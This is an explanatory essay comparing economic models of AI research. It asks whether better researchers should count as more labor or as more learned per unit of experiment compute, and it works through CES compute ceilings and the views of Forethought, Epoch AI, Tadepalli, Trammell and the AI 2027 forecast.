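# Whether better AI researchers count as more labor or get more from each unit of experiment compute

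## How labor, compute and researcher quality combine in models of AI research

AI companies improve their systems by buying more computing power and by improving the software, meaning the algorithms, training methods and code that determine how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. Human researchers have done most of the software work so far, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. Economists and forecasters build mathematical models to estimate how much this could speed up progress. Many of them ask whether it could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

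A model of AI research needs a production function, a formula that relates the resources put into research to the pace of improvement. Those resources are usually researchers' labor and the compute they use for experiments. Researcher quality is harder to place in the formula. A modeler can treat doubling researcher quality as doubling the number of researchers, or assume that it doubles what they learn from each experiment. If compute is fixed, this choice can determine whether progress has a maximum speed that better researchers cannot exceed.

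Nobody has settled the form of the function that combines labor, compute and researcher quality. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that it is "not obvious what this function looks like", because its form depends on the returns to intelligence and on how humans and AI systems differ, neither of which economists understand well. Two of the paper's nine authors add, in a note published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, that the most uncertain relationship in their model is the one between an AI system's capabilities and the rate of algorithmic progress.

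### Labor and compute

Cognitive labor, written L, is the thinking, coding and analysis that human or AI researchers put into research. Experiment compute, K, is the computing power used to run research experiments. Research output, Y, is the resulting pace of improvement in AI software.

AI research needs compute because researchers can seldom work out on paper whether a new architecture or training recipe will help. They train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Both runs occupy processors that a colleague could be using. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so companies test ideas at several scales before they commit to a big run.

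The research organization Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The estimate rests on press reports of figures that OpenAI shared with investors that September, which included projections for the last quarter, and on Epoch's guess that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that 9.6% of that spending went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. They found shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they went public. The remainder is an upper limit on experiment compute, K, because it also paid for synthetic training data and for models that were never released. It is also measured in money rather than computations, and experiments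 leave processors idle more often than final runs do.

AI researchers themselves run on compute, which blurs the line between the two inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, handle this by writing labor as

L = H + A·K_inf / c

where H is human labor, K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same machines can host. Labor can therefore grow enormously during a software intelligence explosion while K stays where it was, and this lopsided growth is the reason that the relation between the two inputs matters so much.

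According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the real bottleneck is the number of experiments, and raw compute is only a stand-in for it. A laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. But researchers may learn mainly from near-frontier experiments, which use a set fraction, such as 1%, of the compute of the largest training run. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because they make the largest run more powerful in the same proportion. That number falls whenever companies scale up their largest runs faster than their research compute.

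### Researcher quality and research taste

Researcher quality, q, is how good a researcher is relative to a reference researcher, whose quality is 1. This single number combines execution skills, such as writing correct code quickly, with research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

Forecasters often separate research taste from coding. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" milestone that covers tasks such as implementing experiments, but not coming up with ideas or deciding which to pursue. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the same group, automated coding speeds up the implementation of experiments, and better taste raises the value of each one.

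Many models leave out quality. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that a common approach sets AI labor equal to compute multiplied by efficiency. As efficiency rises, the same compute runs more copies of the same researcher, but no copy gets smarter. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. Whitfill and Wu's formula for L also describes AI systems that match human researchers and become more numerous. A model in which researchers become better has to include q somewhere in the production function.

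### The CES function and the compute ceiling

The formula that most of this literature uses is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

We can measure compute K and labor L in multiples of their present amounts, so that K, L and output Y all equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labor. At this starting point, a 1% increase in compute raises output by α percent, and a 1% increase in labor raises it by 1−α percent.

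The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, which has a direct meaning. A company that minimizes its costs buys labor and compute until the last dollar it spends on either adds the same amount of output. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, that condition works out, for the CES function, to

K/L = [α/(1−α) × w/r]^(1/(1−ρ))

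If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, the company raises its ratio of compute to labor by about 1/(1−ρ) percent. This number, the elasticity of substitution σ, is the same for any mix of inputs, which is why the function is called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

When ρ equals 1, σ is infinite and one input replaces the other at a constant rate. When ρ is between 0 and 1, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but its limit there is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), with σ = 1. When ρ is below 0, σ is less than 1 and the inputs are complements, so an extra unit of either adds less output as the other becomes relatively scarce. A ρ of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, and a ρ of −1 to a σ of 0.5. In the limit as ρ falls toward minus infinity, output depends only on the scarcer input.

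A negative ρ puts a ceiling on what labor can achieve. Hold K fixed and let L grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ is the same as 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks toward zero. The labor term vanishes from the bracket and leaves [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ), which simplifies to

compute ceiling = α^(1/ρ) × K

With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and K = 1, the ceiling is 0.5 to the power −5, or 32, so unlimited labor would make AI software improve at most 32 times as fast as today. With the same α, the ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1. Forethought puts estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100. There is no ceiling when ρ is 0 or higher.

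The weight α deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Forethought's calculation sets it to 0.5 throughout, but at ρ = −0.2, an α of 0.3 would raise the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and an α of 0.7 would lower it to about 6.

Output also approaches the ceiling slowly. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labor brings output to 10.4, about a third of the ceiling, and a millionfold increase brings it to 23.6.

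The ceiling is a multiple of output at the chosen starting point, and one reader objected to this in the comments on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The reader imagined a world with today's compute and a single slow researcher named Bob. Someone in that world could set Bob's labor to 1, apply the same formula and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only a few times over, yet present-day companies already move far faster than Bob would. The reader also pointed out that the function treats labor and compute the same way, so a negative ρ caps what unlimited compute could do for a fixed staff.

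The post's author replied that the starting point matters but that α = 0.5 is roughly right for today's companies. These companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input is the sole bottleneck. In Bob's world, extra compute would probably be worth almost nothing, and nobody there would choose α = 0.5. On this view, the formula still works as a description of changes from the present, but the height of the ceiling depends on a judgment about how scarce each input is now.

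Fuller models put the CES function inside a growth equation. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement of algorithms as θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ, where F is the CES function and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ sets whether proportional improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms advance. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. The ceiling then applies to research effort, F, and a λ below 1 lowers the limit on the pace of progress further. If λ were 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on effort would limit the speedup to about 5.7 at a given level of A. Treating F as the pace of progress is simpler and is enough to compare the ways of treating quality.

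### Where quality can enter

In the labor form, quality multiplies labor:

Y = F(K, qL)

A researcher of quality 10 then contributes exactly as much as ten reference researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use this idea in one of their proposed measurement methods. They calculate the number of effective AI researchers by multiplying the compute that runs them by C^γ, where C is the capability of the AI model and the exponent γ converts capability into numbers of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise describes AI systems as expanding the "effective R&D workforce" by getting better and faster.

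In the yield form, quality raises what experiments produce. The yield form has a compute-multiplying version,

Y = F(qK, L)

in which a researcher of quality 10 gets from one unit of compute what a reference researcher would get from ten. A term of this kind already sits in one of Whitfill and Wu's models, where they replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, x × K_res / K_tra. Here K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute of the training run, and x reflects how well researchers extrapolate from small runs. If they can draw reliable conclusions from experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant. If x rose with the quality of the researchers, it would enter the formula in the same place as q in F(qK, L).

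The yield form also has a whole-output version:

Y = qF(K, L)

When quality multiplies the whole output, a team of quality 10 produces ten times as much as a reference team with the same headcount and compute. This is equivalent to multiplying both compute and labor by q, so output equals F(qK, qL). Replacing K with qK and L with qL in the CES formula gives both terms in the bracket a factor of q^ρ. Taking that factor outside the bracket and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives q. The formula therefore has constant returns to scale, meaning that multiplying every input by the same number multiplies output by that number.

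The difference between the forms comes down to shares. Define the labor share as

s = (1−α)L^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]

A 1% rise in researcher quality q raises output by s percent in the labor form, 1−s percent in the compute-multiplying form and 1% in the whole-output form. When L = K, s equals 1−α. When ρ is negative and labor grows while compute stays fixed, s falls toward zero. Extra quality then adds almost no output in the labor form, while in the compute-multiplying form the gain from a 1% rise in q approaches 1%, as in the whole-output form. As labor grows, output approaches a ceiling of q × α^(1/ρ) × K in both the compute-multiplying and whole-output forms, but in the labor form the ceiling is α^(1/ρ) × K for every value of q.

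The choice of form matters much less in the Cobb-Douglas case, where ρ = 0. A rise in quality then multiplies output by q^(1−α) in the labor form, by q^α in the compute-multiplying form and by q in the whole-output form, however much labor there is. Because the forms differ only in an exponent, a change of scale turns one into another. If α = 0.5, a researcher who scores 10 on the whole-output scale would score 100 on the labor scale, and the two forms would make the same predictions. No change of scale can do this once ρ is negative, because output in the labor form then has a limit that no value of q can raise. A modeler who assumes a compute ceiling therefore has to decide where q belongs, while one who assumes Cobb-Douglas can place it almost anywhere and correct for it later.

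### A tenfold rise in quality

With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and K = 1 again, output is 1 when L = 1. If every researcher's quality then rises from 1 to 10, qL becomes 10 in the labor form, and 10^−0.2 is 0.631. The bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.631 = 0.815, and raising it to the power −5 gives an output of 2.8. The compute-multiplying form also gives 2.8, because the two inputs have equal weights and equal starting amounts. In the whole-output form, output rises to 10.

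When labor is abundant, at L = 1,000 with the same single unit of compute, output is 10.4 before the rise in quality. In the labor form, the improvement is equivalent to increasing headcount to 10,000, which raises output about 1.5 times, to 15.3. In the compute-multiplying form, it is equivalent to having ten units of compute, which raises output 5.7 times, to 59.9. In the whole-output form, output rises ten times, as before.

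| Labor L (K = 1) | Output at q = 1 | Labor form, F(K, qL), q = 10 | Compute-multiplying form, F(qK, L), q = 10 | Whole-output form, qF(K, L), q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 (gain 2.8×) | 2.8 (gain 2.8×) | 10 (gain 10×) |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 15.3 (gain 1.5×) | 59.9 (gain 5.7×) | 104 (gain 10×) |
| 1,000,000 | 23.6 | 26.3 (gain 1.1×) | 199 (gain 8.4×) | 236 (gain 10×) |
| Unlimited (the ceiling) | 32 | 32 (no gain) | 320 (gain 10×) | 320 (gain 10×) |

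The entries depend on the chosen α and ρ. With ρ = 0 and α = 0.5, the gains would be 3.2, 3.2 and 10 times in every row, and there would be no ceiling.

The row for L = 1 also shows that observing a small team does little to distinguish the labor form from the compute-multiplying form. With equal weights and equal inputs, the two forms give exactly the same result, and they diverge only as the ratio of labor to compute moves away from its present value. Abundant AI labor would change that ratio greatly.

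### Two researchers with the same budget

Suppose a company gives each of two researchers a month and enough compute for twenty test runs. One is a reference researcher, and the other has quality 10.

Under the labor form, the better researcher does the work of ten people. She writes and debugs the code for her runs in a few days and analyzes the results ten times as thoroughly as her colleague could. But she has twenty runs, as he does, and she learns no more from each one than ten researchers like him would. Her speed helps a lot if he was already struggling to prepare twenty runs in a month, but little if he had time to spare.

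Suppose one researcher is ten times as good as another. If researcher quality multiplies compute, she prepares runs no faster than he does, but she learns as much from twenty runs as he does from two hundred. She may discard a weak idea before using any compute on it, settle a question with a run a tenth of the size, or stop a failing run on the first day. If quality multiplies the whole output, she also prepares runs faster, and she produces as much in a month as he does in ten months with ten times the total compute.

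In the labor form, replacing one researcher of quality 10 takes ten reference researchers sharing a single budget of twenty runs, by construction. With the parameters of the worked example, and with one researcher and one budget as the units of L and K, it takes about 810 in the whole-output form, because the extra people have to share the same twenty runs. In that form, no number of reference researchers on that budget could match a researcher of quality 32 or more. The compute-multiplying form also gives ten for a single researcher of quality 10. But if a thousand researchers of that quality shared the budget, their output would be 59.9, whereas the output of any number of reference researchers would stay below 32.

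## The case for counting quality as labor

Most formal models of automated research count researcher quality as labor, a convention they took from growth economics. Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) gave economists a standard way to relate research effort to technology, and models in that tradition measure research labor in efficiency units. A researcher of quality 10 supplies as many units as ten researchers of quality 1, and progress depends only on the total.

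### Adding up researchers

Let R be the total number of efficiency units and A the level of technology. In a Jones-style model, technology grows at the rate

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

θ and λ mean the same as in Whitfill and Wu's equation, and β, which equals their 1−φ, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the research force stays the same size, each advance in A slows the next one. Steady growth in A therefore requires R to grow, with g_A = λ × g_R / β, where g_A and g_R are the growth rates of A and R.

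Measuring labor in efficiency units lets economists use historical pay data to account for researcher quality. Nobody measured the quality of researchers in 1970, but employers recorded their pay. An economist can divide research spending by the wage of a reference researcher to get the labor input, R, in which someone who earned double counts as two researchers. This works to the extent that pay tracks quality.

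In its calculation for the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ to 3/4 and β to 2.4, so a research force that grows 4% a year produces productivity growth of 1.25% a year. It then models AI as faster growth in the number of "effective researchers" and leaves the rest of the equation unchanged. In one scenario, technology reaches about 50 times its starting level after a decade, an advance that would take more than 300 years at the default rate.

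Treating better AI as more researchers also has a practical justification. Recent AI models perform better when they spend longer reasoning about a problem, and the processors that do the extra reasoning could run more copies of the model instead. A company can therefore trade quality against the number of copies and measure both in processor time.

Physical intuition also supports the labor form. A training run with a given configuration gives the same result no matter who launches it. A better researcher may write the code and understand the output faster, but the run itself takes just as long. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output tends to rise by less than AI speeds up the tasks people use it for, because labor accounts for only a fraction of research tasks. This follows from the labor form, where that fraction is the labor share s.

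### Eth and Davidson's feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this approach to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI systems became able to do every task in AI software research and the amount of hardware then stayed fixed.

One toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the second doubling takes three months and the third takes four and a half, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before. If this continued without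 limit, all the doublings would fit into eight months.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson summarize the balance between these forces with a number r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the previous one at r = 0.7, and about 37% less time at r = 3.

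Quality can be converted into labor. A capability improvement counts as one doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This rule also works for weak systems. If early AI researchers needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second from a human expert, ten million of them would count as only a few thousand experts.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. They draw on work by Epoch AI, which uses the number of researchers as a proxy for effort and estimates r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson concede that the average quality of researchers may have changed over the period, which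 a headcount would not reflect.

They then raise their best guess to about 1 to 4, because the figures leave out improvements made after training and most gains in capability. But past progress took place while compute was growing, so they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. The cut is a judgment, since the model has no separate term for experiment compute. Davidson later described it as assuming ρ = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, in which fixed compute slows research but never caps it.

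Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek keep the same foundations in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which presents a newer growth model where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. They find that automation can offset diminishing returns through these links and through the extra output that pays for further research.

### A ceiling borrowed from manufacturing

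Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the assumption that researchers' effort is enough, because research also needs data from experiments, which take compute. As circumstantial evidence, Epoch AI notes that of the software fields it compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. It grants that this evidence can't show how well labor could replace compute.

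Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in AI research, so it cited Oberfield and Raval (2014), who found a value of 0.7 in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that even this value would make any software-only singularity fizzle out after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency.

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson tried to reconstruct the argument behind Epoch AI's limit of "less than an order of magnitude", though he admits that he doesn't know where that figure comes from. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With α = 0.5, the compute ceiling is 0.5 to the power −2.5, or just under 6 times today's pace. (Without rounding, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is about 5.) Epoch AI's figure also limits the total gain in efficiency, while Davidson's limits how fast gains arrive.

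The maximum speed holds however good the researchers are only because L includes their quality. Davidson makes this explicit when he presents the objection, saying that the maximum speed applies "no matter how smart they are or how quickly they think". The last column of the table below follows his figures for maximum speed, and the two columns before it use the same formula.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace if researchers are 10 times as good | Pace if researchers are 1,000 times as good | Maximum pace |
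|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13.4 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No maximum |

The figures are multiples of today's pace, with compute fixed and α = 0.5. If researchers improve tenfold, the choice of ρ matters fairly little. If they improve a thousandfold, the pace could double or increase thirtyfold, depending on ρ.

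Epoch AI also observed that software libraries, and later language models, had already automated much of the programming in research, yet scientific progress had not dramatically accelerated. This is consistent with research tasks being complements. As Epoch AI says, it is weaker evidence on experiment compute. It also dates from early 2025, before AI systems did as much of the coding at AI companies as they do now.

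### Why ρ may lie closer to zero

Davidson does not think the economic estimates carry over to AI research. Several of his reasons are compatible with counting researcher quality as labor, because they concern only how strongly compute limits what labor can contribute.

Most studies measure how output responds to extra labor within a year or so, and studies of longer periods tend to find a ρ nearer zero. Charles Jones proposed an explanation in 2003. A factory that doubles its staff overnight gets little from the new workers because it has no more machines than before. Over the years, its engineers find production methods that suit the new mix of people and machines, so the shortage of machines limits output less.

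Davidson expects AI research to go through the same adjustment. A sudden influx of millions of AI researchers would at first speed up progress only modestly. But fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize research around abundant labor in days or weeks instead of decades, so the long-run value of ρ would soon apply. In an extreme example, he notes that enough AI researchers could simulate an experiment without any experiment compute by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would be impractical, but it shows that labor can in principle replace compute.

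The speed of the adjustment is the weak point. A company that wants to rely on smaller experiments must run some large ones to check which small ones it can trust. If developing the new methods takes compute, thinking faster doesn't shorten that part of the work.

His other statistical objection is that the data behind estimates of ρ typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. With compute fixed and α = 0.5, doubling labor raises output by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4. But as labor keeps growing, output rises without limit if ρ is 0, while it levels off below 6 times its starting value if ρ is −0.4. Economists can also infer ρ from how companies adjust their inputs when prices change, but they still have to assume that the same ρ holds far outside the range they observed.

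Davidson adds that a company needs only one way to improve AI that doesn't use much compute. It might improve how it prompts models or the software it builds around them, neither of which usually requires large training runs. Each route has its own ρ, and companies would shift their effort toward the route with the most favorable value. This helps only if the routes that use little compute don't run out of improvements too soon.

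Davidson considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely, partly for these reasons and partly because he thinks smarter researchers would get far more out of their experiments. He argues that values in this range give similar results while labor is up to about a thousand times the human contribution. For a thousandfold increase in labor, the table shows a pace of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0, so the similarity is loose. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. He calls these numbers very tentative.

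### Whether experiments get cheaper

Davidson replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. This changes the compute term, so the research function becomes F(A × K, qL), where A is the efficiency of algorithms. The ceiling set by compute K then rises as software improves, while quality q still multiplies only labor L. Better researchers cannot exceed the current ceiling, but the algorithms they discover raise it for everyone afterward.

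The reply is that the true second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which better algorithms do not increase. If so, the ceiling does not change.

Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments at ever smaller fractions of the frontier scale. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That is encouraging, but predicting how a chosen design will scale is easier than predicting whether an untested idea will still help at a thousand times the size.

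Davidson also argues that the rejoinder doesn't fit the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If these experiments limited progress, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but he sees no sign that it did. This history rules out the strictest version of the rejoinder, in which nothing can make up for missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because the number of AI researchers also grew, and their extra work could have offset the loss.

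### A thousand students and one leading researcher

Both sides of the dispute over ρ assume that researchers can be added together. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, challenges this assumption. If efficiency units are right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, as well as the idea that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

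One could defend efficiency units as an approximation that only has to work for people an AI company might hire. Two solid engineers may well do the work of one very good one. But forecasts of an intelligence explosion apply the approximation far outside that range, to millions of copies of systems that may be worse than the best humans at some parts of the job.

Tadepalli replaces the single total with a range of research tasks, all necessary. Humans can do any of them, while AI systems can do a share *a*, which he calls capability. Efficiency is the amount of work one unit of compute does on the tasks AI can do. The tasks are complements (their elasticity of substitution σ is below 1), so plenty of work on some cannot fully make up for a shortage on others.

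Suppose first that AI labor becomes unlimited on the tasks AI can do, while L human researchers handle the rest. Research output then cannot exceed

L / (1−a)^(1/(1−σ))

With Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, this limit is about 6 times what the humans would produce alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. The students face the same limit. They can take over any quantity of the easier tasks, but the tasks none of them can do still limit the research.

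If AI learns to do nearly every task without needing less compute to run, the fixed stock of compute is spread more thinly across tasks. Total output cannot exceed the work that humans and compute supply together.

In this model, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires every doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double efficiency. Otherwise, the supply of AI labor doesn't keep up as ideas get harder to find. Each doubling must also more than double the limit set by the tasks only humans can do.

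Tadepalli puts recent growth at 0.92 log points a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff (0.69 would be a doubling every year). The ratio is 1.07, barely above the required 1.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. Time horizons have grown at 1.93 log points a year since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the distribution of task lengths, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work that only humans could do. The resulting capability ratio is 3.45, far above 1.

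Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Capability alone was sufficient in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on efficiency growth, for which his four sources give rates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

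Like Epoch AI, he had to take σ from other work, because no one has estimated how well AI labor replaces human labor across research tasks. His value of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy. Using an outside estimate matters less here because σ accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty in his results.

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but, as he states, leaves out experiment compute, K. Progress in his model is limited by tasks that AI cannot do or by a shortage of AI labor, and a compute limit could still stop an explosion in draws where both of his conditions hold. Whitfill and Wu, by contrast, estimated how well labor replaces research compute. The economist Benjamin Jones makes a division similar to Tadepalli's in a Northwestern University working paper on AI in research generally, where progress depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its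 productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks.

Tadepalli also keeps efficiency units within each task, so an AI system that does a task superbly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower price. If a system became better than any human at choosing research directions, this would appear in his model only as a gain in efficiency on that task, which he lists among the model's limitations. Yet choosing directions is probably where a researcher like Radford has the largest advantage over a crowd of students, so the original objection still applies where it was strongest. With a negative ρ, the whole-output form handles that case without dividing research into tasks, because a good enough researcher can outdo any crowd on the same experiment budget.

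### Limits on dividing the work

Even when researchers are equally good, doubling their number may not double their output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts goods with ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work into different useful pieces, do these at the same time and combine the results.

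The exponent λ in Jones-style models already allows for some duplication, but it stays constant however many researchers there are. With λ = 0.75, doubling R multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 178, and the pace keeps rising without limit as R grows. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

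He expects the useful pieces to run out at some point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits him with one way to model this, in which a fast-growing population of AI researchers would take the easily divided tasks first, so researchers added later would face work that is harder to share.

Trammell calls the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology". Either researchers or this technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents on one project.

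If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research force grows, the conventional results hold. If it improves more slowly than the research force grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we could learn little about the parallelization limit from historical estimates of r, because that limit has rarely applied.

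AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell therefore expects that automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but he doubts that it would remove the limit. Research is also limited by the order in which computations must happen, since many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More processors allow more runs at once without shortening any of them. That constraint would hold back a company even if it had unlimited experiment compute.

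Trammell's limit applies to the number of researchers, and he treats smarter AI systems with better research taste as a separate way for automation to speed up research. Measuring labor in efficiency units removes this distinction. If λ is 0.75, replacing one reference researcher with one of quality 10 multiplies the pace of progress by 5.6 rather than 10, the same as hiring nine more reference researchers. The formula applies this discount because ten researchers duplicate some of each other's work, but it applies the same discount to a single researcher of quality 10, who has no colleagues to duplicate.

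## The case for counting quality as yield per experiment

Forecasters who count quality as yield per experiment argue that a researcher with better judgment learns more from a fixed experiment budget, and that adding colleagues with ordinary judgment cannot substitute for better judgment.

### Choosing experiments and carrying them out

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland separate implementing experiments from choosing them, which takes research taste. They expect AI systems to take over implementation first, because developers have plenty of code to train on and can check code more easily than research ideas. Their median guess was that the first superhuman coder would have the research taste of a 25th-percentile researcher.

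They estimated that such a system would speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold, but software progress only about fivefold. Most of the fivefold gain comes from better use of compute. When code is ready almost at once, a company can put all its processors behind its most valuable project, which they think is worth a factor of 1.5 to 3. It can also replace large experiments with smaller ones (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early (1.2 to 2), and test more variables in each run (1.1 to 1.5). So even plain coding labor raises what a company gets from each unit of compute, though more coders add little once every run is free of bugs and every processor is busy.

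Past that point the forecast depends on taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that does the best human researcher's job faster and in many copies, and they expect it to make software progress 25 times as fast as humans alone would. A superintelligent AI researcher is as fast and runs in as many copies, but its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best's lead over the median. They raise its multiplier to 250. The extra factor of ten comes from a small survey that put the gap in taste between the median and best researchers at a factor of 3.25, since two such gaps multiply to about 10.6. Only taste improves between the two systems, and the whole pace of progress rises in proportion, which is the whole-output version of the yield form.

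Some critics invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If 10% of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the speed of today's tasks doesn't limit the speed of progress. If researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI doesn't speed up that half, the law caps the speedup at a factor of two. But if an AI system picks experiments that are each five times as valuable, progress is five times as fast with the same amount of implementation. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves open whether experiments that good exist and how anyone would learn to recognize them.

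On the first point, they answer that AI could exceed the best humans at selecting experiments by a factor of at least 1,000. They argue that the gap between median and top researchers shows no sign of flattening near the top, and that it would be an odd coincidence if the best person alive were at the limit. By analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the unseen part of a range is about as large as the part already seen, they guess that a vastly larger human population would contain someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researchers. They call this guess highly speculative. The coincidence argument is a good reason to expect some room above the best humans, but it doesn't support a factor of 1,000.

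Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe that imagined person as needing a tenth of the resources to make the same algorithmic progress. This is a different claim, and it matches the compute-multiplying version, F(qK, L). With a negative ρ, the two versions give similar gains only when labor is abundant. The forecast has no explicit production function, so they did not have to choose between the two versions.

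The AI 2027 scenario's answer to the compute bottleneck is that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, gives the sceptics' reply in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which is that if only smarter-than-human researchers can get around the bottleneck, an intelligence explosion cannot begin until AI systems have passed the human level.

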